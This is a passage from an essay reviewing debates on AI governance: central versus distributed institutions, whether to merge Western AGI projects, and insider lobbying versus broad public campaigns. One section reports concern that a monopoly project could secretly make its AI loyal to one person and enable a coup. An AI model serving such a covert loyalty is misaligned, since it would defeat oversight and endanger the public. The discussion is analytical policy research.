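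This kind of learning only works if the centres share their results honestly and differ enough for the comparison to be informative. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, review research on group decisions and conclude that people with varied knowledge tend to do better together than similar people, while groups whose members are highly correlated tend to do worse. Five agencies that all rely on the same few advisers may therefore do little better than a single agency.

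No one can learn from a failure that leads to extinction, as Bostrom pointed out. Polycentric governance therefore seems better suited to working out how to inspect laboratories than to deciding whether one of them may run an experiment that could end civilisation.

Cihon and colleagues use the history of international institutions to ask whether AI should have a single global body. One argument for such a body is its political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental treaties have no such centre, since nothing obliges them to defer to the UN Environment Programme when they overlap. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and only a later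 amendment dealt with this conflict with climate goals. The WTO example shows that a central body can be powerful, but not that its power does good, since it made other negotiators more timid about protecting the environment.

A single body may also be cheaper and easier to take part in. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and staff, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them. Charities face similar costs in following meetings about AI around the world. Having many separate institutions can exclude those who cannot afford the travel, even if the system looks open to everyone.

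Central bodies take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26 per cent after eight months of talks. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. AI developers could establish their own practices much faster.

Once established, a central institution can also be hard to reform and vulnerable to outside influence. Critics accused the WHO of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s. Lobbyists may find one central body easier to capture than many separate ones, and an ineffective body can stand in the way of a better one. But Cihon and colleagues point out that a patchwork of institutions is vulnerable too,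 because powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting. They suggest limiting the damage through regular renegotiation, or rules that expire unless members renew them.

Any treaty also has to trade membership against the strictness of its rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without Senate approval, but it later left anyway. Smaller agreements can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Some scholars credit the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership with obtaining voluntary climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. The trade-off matters for AI because the states leading its development are likely to be among the least willing to accept strict rules.

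Having several bodies lets governments and campaigners choose where to negotiate, with mixed results. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property in trade from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and won a ban elsewhere, through the Ottawa Treaty. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

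Cihon and colleagues are equally undecided about coordination. One body can keep its policies consistent, but separate bodies can also learn to cooperate. For example, the postwar tariff agreement and many regional trade treaties merged into the WTO, although this took decades.

They conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate and deal with problems that nobody else covers, and then deciding whether AI needs more centralisation. This is reasonable, but the historical evidence is thin. As they recognise, the WTO and the World Bank had American support, so the strength of both institutions may have come from the United States and not from their central structure. All these institutions also had time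 to fail and recover, which a body responsible for an existential risk might not have.

### One Western AGI project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines the narrower question of how racing, security and the concentration of power would change if Western governments merged the companies now trying to build AGI into one project.

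Combining Western companies' work in a single project would presumably reduce racing between them, which may lead them to neglect safety. The reduction might be modest, however, because regulation could restrain separate companies too, and teams within a single project can also compete. Rivalry also has some advantages, since companies examine one another's products for faults and may publish safety research to look responsible.

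The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power could increase the American lead and leave more time for caution later, which is also the hope behind Forethought's Intelsat plan. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, stopping at the dangerous moment might be politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead.

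A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government in securing them. It would also be a more attractive target, and spying might begin earlier. If it were very large, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's models would be harder to steal, but that China would make a greater effort to steal them. They are more confident that a merger would protect the models from less capable thieves. The US government could also help several companies protect themselves, or require them to do so.

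Their main worry is that a monopoly would concentrate power. Competing developers have a reason to sell their best systems widely, because customers could otherwise go elsewhere, but a monopoly could keep those systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, and fewer outside experts could discover that somebody had secretly made its AI loyal to one person. They think this would increase the risk of a coup and of a permanent dictatorship. A government could write safeguards into the project's rules, but they ask what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it became enormously powerful.

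They tentatively oppose a merger, and say that nobody should be very confident that it would be good. They reach this view partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who put it much higher could accept most of their analysis and still favour a single project, especially if separate companies turned out to be impossible to regulate. Each extra project also gives somebody another chance to release a dangerous system, which may matter more than the rivalry between projects.

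Hadshar and Davidson expect the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. An arrangement could also mix central and decentralised control. A single project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt them and sell access, or several projects could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

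Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later tried to work out the best version of an international project. The Intelsat plan partly answers the question about safeguards because it places computing centres abroad and divides the models, and physical arrangements like these are harder to ignore than rules.

### When attack is much cheaper than defence

The main objection to distributed defence is that some attacks may be far cheaper than any protection against them. Households could not defend themselves against the homemade nuclear bombs Bostrom imagined, and suing the culprit afterwards would be pointless. Defenders would have to protect every city, because an attacker would need to find only one unprotected city.

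The best reply is that defenders are much richer than most attackers, so they can often afford a sufficient defence even when attack is much cheaper. Suppose that a terrorist group spends $1 million on an engineered virus and that adequate protection, including air filters, costs 10,000 times as much. The world can easily afford that $10 billion, and the same filters would work against the next airborne virus. By Bostrom's estimate, his surveillance system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Anyone who thinks the world could pay for that should also ask how much clean air, testing and secure software the same money would buy.

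Central control is also harder when attacks are easy to carry out. Inspectors can visit a large weapons factory, but if a dangerous weapon can be made in a kitchen, the authorities have to watch every kitchen to catch the attacker in time. Surveillance therefore has to become more intrusive as attacks become easier, which also makes it more useful to a would-be dictator.

But the reply assumes that enough money can buy a defence. No amount would buy one against Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, and even imperfect surveillance would save more people than air filters, which would not help. Distributed defence is more promising where an attack must pass through something that people can protect, such as indoor air or a computer network. Even then, the defence has to be in place early, which may be impossible if AI develops faster than builders can renovate offices or programmers can replace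 old software.

Nobody knows which kind of threat will come first. Clean air and secure computers would be worth having even if they could not stop it, because they also protect people from ordinary flu and hackers.

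## The case for working through experts and officials

Whether one authority or many end up controlling a dangerous technology, somebody first has to persuade governments and companies to change what they do. People worried about AI have mostly relied on an insider strategy of taking jobs at AI companies, advising officials and writing for think tanks.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a news report from late 2025, credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. But the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that President Trump rescinded the order and that EU lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key parts of the Act. Officials can easily undo what earlier officials did if few voters would object.

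### Staying on good terms with the companies

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander argues that people who fear AI avoid treating its makers the way environmentalists treat oil companies because they would lose a useful alliance. The companies pay for safety teams and let them study the newest models. Most other AI researchers are neutral or friendly towards safety work, but if campaigners tried to stop their research, these researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Companies on good terms with safety advocates might also agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

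Alexander also thinks that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt the companies that respond to it. In 2022 he counted DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among these, and argued that if they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asks whether we would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. The dates are invented, and he admits that a delay of thirty years might change the answer, because safety research could make much more progress in that time.

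Insiders depend on the goodwill of the companies they want to restrain. A safety team that needs a company's money and models is badly placed to demand that the company stop. In a survey quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the situation to people very worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. He said anyone looking at that might suspect that something was going wrong.

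In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objects to the idea that pressing for caution would betray the companies. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and the median researcher in a survey she cites put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. If campaigners fear punishment by the companies, she thinks they should say so and not call it loyalty. She also points out that most people with a stake in AI don't belong to the safety community, so they could campaign against the companies without betraying anyone.

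Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough to slow AI down considerably, though she admits she has little evidence for this. If she is right, talking to these leaders could achieve more than a very large march, provided they stayed convinced when a competitor overtook them.

### The fear of starting a race

An older reason for insiders to keep quiet was that a public warning might make things worse. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, wanted countries to cooperate on AI but warned against publicising the idea of an arms race too openly. A friend had pointed out that governments might take the idea seriously and start racing sooner.

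In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor similarly predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, it will develop AI for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. One reader replied that this worry had kept the field away from governments until two or three years earlier.

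The fear proved partly justified. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and brought the danger to a wide audience. Transformer reports that it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which has tried to build superintelligence, and Alexander thinks that OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind.

It is less clear that this supports the insider strategy. The founders of OpenAI included a billionaire and a technology investor, the sort of people insiders try to persuade. DeepMind had found its first investor through Yudkowsky rather than through a bestselling book. Anthropic began when safety researchers left OpenAI to start a more careful company. An ordinary voter who is frightened by reading about superintelligence cannot start an AI company. If warnings cause races, the most dangerous people to warn are those with the money or power to enter one, including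 the officials insiders want to brief.

Whether it is worth racing also depends on how likely disaster is. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, but a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that, if anyone builds, both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. A player who builds alone gives up one unit and has equal chances of gaining or losing ten, for an expected loss of one. If both build, each has an expected loss of six. A player who holds back while the other builds loses ten whether or not there is a catastrophe. If both hold back, neither loses anything. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

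If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player will build anyway, joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90 per cent. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and extinction would surely be worse than losing a race. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 8 per cent. Over a wide range of risks, then, the players' main problem is convincing each other that they will hold back, and secrecy would make that harder.

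MIRI, once mainly a research institute, gave up the quiet approach in 2023 and turned to policy and broad communication. According to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it did so because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to discuss extinction. By then several companies were already racing, so staying quiet could do much less to prevent a race.

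### What a movement would ask for

In September 2025 the researcher and writer Anton Leicht made a newer case against going public. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* advises donors and organisations not to fund a popular movement or associate with one. At the time, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and the campaign group PauseAI was growing. Leicht's reasons are mostly predictions about how campaigners, legislators and the public would behave, so they should be testable.

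Leicht first argues that useful policy requests change faster than a movement can. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit on training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, would already have been unworkable by the time he wrote. The right policy depends partly on how good Chinese models are and how much computation goes into running models rather than training them. A small group of experts can change its mind when these facts change, but people who joined a movement for one demand may see a new one as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one policy, and Leicht thinks nobody could easily have transferred their support to another issue.

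A movement might avoid this problem by asking for something simple. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* discusses the possibility that people who hear "Pause AI" take away the broader message that AI is dangerous and that there is a feasible solution that does not involve building it. MIRI likewise has one main demand, a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced systems. Its proposed treaty would let a technical body adjust the exact limits, so supporters would not need to keep up with them.

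Grace adds that a movement that only wants to slow AI down doesn't need to understand it well. Public dislike of genetic engineering held the technology back even though few people knew how it worked, and badly designed regulations often slow industries. This reply doesn't help someone who wants AI development to continue under better safety tests, since a badly designed rule could delay the tests too.

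Leicht worries that legislators would respond to a vague demand for regulation with laws that please the public and do nothing about catastrophic risk. He would also be unhappy with a movement that stuck to demanding a pause. He has since called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. Studying movements will not resolve the part of this disagreement that is about which policy is best. But a campaign group could measure how flexible its members are by sending a revised request to a random half of them and the old one to the rest, then comparing how many in each half contacted their representatives.

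Leicht's second reason is that nobody can tell whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits and still judge their success by the number of deaths. AI campaigners have no similar measure, and some apparent victories might be harmful. For example, if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, this might look like restraint while making the danger harder to notice.

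Insiders cannot see whether the risk is falling either. Ord and MacAskill, who both study these risks professionally, disagree widely about the total. A small group can argue about whether a law helped, but a large movement needs a simpler sign of progress. It could count laws passed or data centres inspected, but a campaign that counts laws may end up wanting laws for their own sake. A varied panel of experts could instead estimate the risk before and after a major law takes effect. If they could not agree even on whether the risk had risen or fallen, Leicht would be right that a movement has no measure of progress to guide it, though the experts advising ministers would lack one too.

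### Larger causes nearby

Leicht expects that more popular causes would take over an AI safety movement. Few people will march because of a complicated argument about losing control of machines, so organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality or the environment. These recruits would want the movement to work on their own concerns, and the extinction argument would be too weak to hold it together.

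Some evidence supports this. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes people worried about catastrophe as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI that had formed in the United States by 2026. A bill for a moratorium on AI did not define "safe" or "effective", or discuss how to reach an international treaty. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

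The best reply is that these causes will shape AI policy whether or not safety advocates join them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the laws. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) predicts that most people involved in AI politics will from now on care about it mainly because of their existing beliefs and agendas. On this view, staying away gives safety advocates less influence over a coalition that already exists, and does not keep their cause pure.

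Both sides make claims about what happens to people after they join. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. A longer study could recruit people through their worries about jobs or data centres and check a year later whether they also supported limits on superintelligence. If they did, Leicht's fear of a takeover would look exaggerated. Researchers could also compare the bills that broad coalitions support with those that experts draft to see which provisions survive.

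### How legislators read public support

Much of the public already favours regulating AI, and Leicht thinks building a movement could waste this advantage. He gives the example of the 2025 Senate vote against blocking state AI laws, where legislators believed the opposition was genuine. If donors had organised the opposition, supporters of the block could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign presented as spontaneous. PauseAI took part, but Leicht thinks its role was too small to cause this problem.

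Leicht argues that recruiting members with donors' money weakens a small movement's influence on legislators, even though a vote counts the same whoever paid to win it. Legislators, on this account, care little about the movement's own 5,000 votes. They treat its members as a sample of a much larger public, and members recruited by donors are poor evidence of what everyone else thinks.

This point also applies to the insider strategy. Leicht himself says that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money comes from and dismiss advice linked to its main donors. Keeping quiet has not protected safety advocates from suspicion. The investor Marc Andreessen has described their efforts to communicate the risks as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". They also face opposition from Leading the Future, a network of political committees that is backed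 by investors and AI executives and has reported raising more than $75 million.

How much it matters that donors fund a campaign depends on how legislators interpret the funding. Researchers could test this by showing legislative staff identical records of calls from constituents, telling half of the staff that a funded group had organised the calls, and asking everyone how seriously they would take the calls. If the two halves gave similar answers, donors would have little reason to avoid paying organisers. If staff took the calls much less seriously when told about the funding, donors might do better to support groups that already had members.

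### What protest does to experts

Leicht's last reason is that protests could damage the experts' own reputation. Most people know little about AI safety, so a dramatic protest may be the first they hear of it. Opponents can then blame respectable researchers for whatever the protesters say. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when the public can clearly tell the two groups apart. He doubts that the public could do so if the same donors paid for both.

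The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, encountered this risk when it hired John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said that he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

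Transformer suggests that a larger movement might make violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. That is plausible, but Leicht's worry about reputation remains, since one attacker can embarrass a movement of any size.

A better reply is that the experts may have less credibility to lose than Leicht assumes. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, says that outsiders struggle to judge how far to trust the field's stated motives, especially when acting on those motives looks much like seeking power. Private meetings and close ties to AI companies do not reassure them.

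Some evidence also suggests that officials will listen to people who speak bluntly. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. ControlAI combines these briefings with advertising to the general public. The figures are ControlAI's own, however, and a lawmaker can sign a statement without voting for a costly law. The group also wasn't staging the sort of disruptive protest that Leicht fears most. Surveys taken before and after a well-publicised protest could show whether people who heard about it came to trust AI researchers less.

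### Narrow groups with their own members

Leicht would prefer a mixture of small organisations, each representing people with a particular stake in AI. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Trade unions could campaign about work, and artists about copyright. Such groups have clear aims, so people promoting other causes would find it harder to take them over. Because the public would not think of them primarily as AI safety groups, their mistakes would do less damage to safety researchers.

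This is more decentralised than the usual insider strategy, since each group would choose its own demands and a very mixed crowd would not have to agree on one policy. But if the main AI safety donors quietly paid for a dozen such groups, opponents could accuse all of the groups of astroturfing, and the charge might be fairer than if the donors had openly funded a single movement.

The groups' demands may also have little to do with extinction. A law against abusive images can protect children without making a dangerous training run less likely, and a copyright settlement might satisfy artists while AI development continued as before. Leicht expects narrow groups to provide political cover and pressure from one policy fight to the next, while experts still decide what to ask for on catastrophic risk. For this to work, legislators who have just given a youth group or a union what it wanted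 must then act on the experts' requests as well.

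## The case for a broad public coalition

Leicht's narrow groups would leave experts to decide what to ask for on extinction risk. Supporters of a broad public coalition want many more people to help decide, for three reasons that they often don't distinguish. The first is legitimacy, because people who bear a risk should have a say in it. The second is knowledge, because a small group of similar people will tend to miss the same things. The third is power, because perhaps only organised voters, workers and customers can outweigh an industry's money.

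These reasons call for different kinds of public involvement. A hundred citizens chosen by lot could make a policy more legitimate even if they had no means of getting it passed. Film actors can win concessions by striking, although they represent only actors.

### Who gets to accept the risk

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that decisions about which risks humanity takes must be democratic. They criticise the field as insiders. When they published the 2021 version, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

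Cremer and Kemp's main charge is that a narrow moral outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has shaped the study of existential risk. The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much total well-being as possible, so for them creating happy people can be as good as making existing people happy. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future. Few people are likely to hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90 per cent of whom were male.

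This outlook affects what counts as a disaster. Bostrom later refined his definition so that permanently failing to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, would also be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that this would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, merely because the society's technology had stopped advancing.

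Asking the public is also a useful safeguard against extreme sacrifices. Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born. On that estimate, someone who simply adds up lives should accept the deaths of a billion people today to lower the risk of extinction by anything more than 1 in 500,000. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most researchers of wanting such a trade, but they think ordinary citizens would refuse it.

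Attempts to reduce a risk can do harm. Cremer and Kemp expect frightened governments to grab emergency powers, as the United States did with the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This may be partly because governments used more of these powers where things were already going badly. Some people would find Bostrom's surveillance system reassuring and others appalling. Cremer and Kemp therefore want citizens' assemblies to examine such proposals, and a wider public to approve them, before anyone carries them out.

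Cremer and Kemp answer the objection that researchers only write papers and decide nothing. They say the field deliberately seeks influence and has gained some, for example on a report by the UN Secretary-General and through advice to the British government. A stronger objection is that nobody has to be a transhumanist to oppose extinction, which would kill everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this and want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

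They may also overestimate how much the outlook determines policy. They complain that its followers usually dismiss the option of stopping a dangerous technology, but MIRI came out of the same transhumanist circle and now proposes a halt that could last for decades.

It is also unclear whom to ask. An AI system built in California could kill people in Indonesia, who cannot vote in California, and most of the people with something at stake may not have been born yet. The argument also does not lead directly to a mass movement, because people who go on marches are self-selected and could be as unrepresentative of the public as academic philosophers are. If the aim is legitimacy, a random sample of citizens who have heard the evidence is probably better than a very large demonstration.

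### What a small group might miss

Cremer and Kemp also argue that a more varied field would make fewer mistakes. They rely on a model by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which people use their own methods to search for the best solution to a hard problem. The most able individuals tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. In a mixed group, one member can often carry on where another got stuck, so the group can do better even if each of its members is less able. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds on this to argue that inclusive democracies will, on average, choose better than a wise few.

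However, the model assumes that everyone recognises a better solution once somebody finds it. That is reasonable if the problem is a broken machine, because people can switch it on to see whether a repair worked. But people disagree about how best to reduce the risk of extinction, and they cannot find out by trying. A larger and more varied group will produce more ideas, but it may have no better way of choosing between them.

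The risk of shared blind spots seems real. Cremer and Kemp note that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who doubt the danger from AI rarely become AI safety leaders. A poll of these leaders will therefore show a lot of concern partly because of who is in it.

Answers depend on who is asked and on how the question is put. In a survey reported in RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3,718 AI researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, although more mentioned the control or "alignment" of future systems. Researchers sounded more worried in the survey Grace cites, which asked them to put a probability on extinction. The two answers are compatible, because a person who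 sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about something that is already happening. AI researchers also have a bias of their own, since few people like to think that their work is dangerous.

Cremer and Kemp hope that democracy will restrain extreme policies. They note that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. This caution is useful when a government wants to do something reckless, but it can also block protective measures. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is far too wary of nuclear power. A public that rejects nuclear power may end up with more coal.

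The public probably knows most about how AI affects ordinary institutions. A nurse may notice that colleagues have stopped checking a machine's advice, and someone who has lived under a police state may see how officials would abuse a monitoring system. Neither is likely to know how much computation a treaty should allow. These differences in knowledge are a reason to involve more people, but not to involve everyone in every question.

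### Votes, strikes and money

A legitimate and well-informed proposal can still lose to a well-funded opponent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues with low salience. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, whatever their opinion on it. Lobbying works best when few people are paying attention. Once voters care enough about an issue to remove a legislator over it, a donation may no longer make up for the votes the legislator would lose by siding with the donor.

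Workers can apply pressure without waiting for an election. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* describes how Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to get safeguards against AI-written scripts and digital copies of performers. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone warfare, after its employees protested.

In both cases the employers needed the protesters. This advantage may not last, because a strike costs a company less if AI can do the strikers' work. If so, workers who want limits on AI have more power to demand them now than they will later.

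### What taking part involves

Public engagement can take several forms. One is the citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear experts, discuss an issue and vote on recommendations. Cremer and Kemp report that climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes, including laws against ecocide, and that people often become more concerned once they study an issue. But most assemblies can only advise. A report in the Social Science Research Council's collection, drawing on cases of public participation in AI from every continent, argues that participation also needs "hard civic power".

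Local organising usually concerns something nearby, such as a planned data centre. Residents sign petitions, speak at hearings and press councillors to refuse permission. *AI backlash is brewing*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities that complain that officials consult them without listening. Officials can ignore residents just as they can ignore an assembly, although angry residents can vote councillors out.

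Unions and professional bodies already have members, staff and subscriptions, so nobody has to build them. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*, the Society of Authors, the actors' union Equity and three other creative workers' organisations launched a campaign for new British rules on AI.

Donors can also pay video makers to explain AI risks to people who would never read a policy paper. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s which found that voters took their views mainly from opinion leaders in their own communities. Today such a leader may be someone with a large online following. Opponents could call this funding astroturfing, as they could with paid organisers.

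These activities do not automatically form a movement. In June 2025, Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence that no movement was yet holding AI to account. It thinks a movement needs shared grievances, leaders with a good story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. A movement also needs a trigger, such as the Chernobyl disaster was for the anti-nuclear movement. For existential risk, the trigger would have to be a disaster that most people survived, and campaigners can't rely on one happening.

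### Extinction first or everyday harms first

Supporters of a broad coalition disagree about what to tell people. PauseAI and MIRI lead with the risk of extinction. Others would begin with whatever already worries people about AI, such as their jobs, their children, surveillance or a nearby data centre.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue for focusing on everyday harms. They work for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI. They do not name a funder in their paper. All three organisations work on public campaigns or policy, so they have some interest in finding that the public can be won over.

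Advocates of a broad public coalition draw part of their evidence from Seismic's own survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). In June 2025, Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. When asked specifically about harms from AI, 60 per cent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

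Everyday harms have no obvious lead in these figures. Trippenbach and colleagues say that about 60 per cent of people in various polls also express concern about losing control of AI, as high as the figure for relationships. Respondents can easily say yes to each worry in turn, so such polls cannot show which one would get people to act.

For that reason, Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. On average, each person saw each message just over three times.

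Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well and varied least. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it came last in every group is too strong.

This method ranks messages against one another, so something would come last even if every message were persuasive. The result therefore does not show that talk of extinction fails to move people. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, and without it the theme would have averaged about zero. A clumsy line about extinction could have had a similar effect. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that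 people will listen to a warning about catastrophe if they can picture the weapon.

Social Change Lab's British trial gives independent support. According to its account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, extinction again came last, this time out of 11 arguments. Environmental damage, which Trippenbach and colleagues had not included among their themes, came first. The trial also linked anger to action, which may partly explain why data centres attract so much opposition, since residents can be angry with a particular company about a particular building. Jobs are a less straightforward theme, because people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

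Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why people respond weakly to extinction: they avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case because it affected public opinion although no such war had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means that a frightening message can work once people have something to compare it with.

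Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from more immediate problems. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but they remained much more worried about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

The best argument for leading with extinction is that it recruits people who want the right remedy. Someone who joins because of job losses might be satisfied with generous redundancy pay. Suppose that a message about jobs attracts four times as many recruits as one about extinction, and that all the extinction recruits support strict limits on dangerous AI. The jobs message then brings in more supporters of those limits only if over a quarter of its recruits back them. Neither survey measured what share of them would.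 Leicht's fear that other causes would capture the movement amounts to a guess that the share is low.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that it is high, or that campaigners can raise it. They agree with Leicht that a popular movement devoted narrowly to AI safety is a bad idea. They think laws that people demand because of everyday harms can later help prevent catastrophes. For example, outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that the outrage might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

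Whether a child-safety law also helps reduce existential risk depends on its details. An auditor with the right to inspect a company's models could check for dangerous abilities as well as for harm to children, but an age limit would do nothing about those abilities.

Seismic's survey also suggests that one message will not suit everyone. Seismic asked people to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposed statements, then sorted them into twenty groups by their answers. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, uses AI a lot, fears for its own jobs and protests more often than average. Seismic estimates that it includes 20 million people across the five countries. The World Guardians, who number about 31 million, feel more secure in their jobs but worry about future generations. Seismic singled out groups like these because they combined concern with a habit of civic action, so they show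 where a campaign might start but not how ready the rest of the public is to act.

### Wide support and low salience

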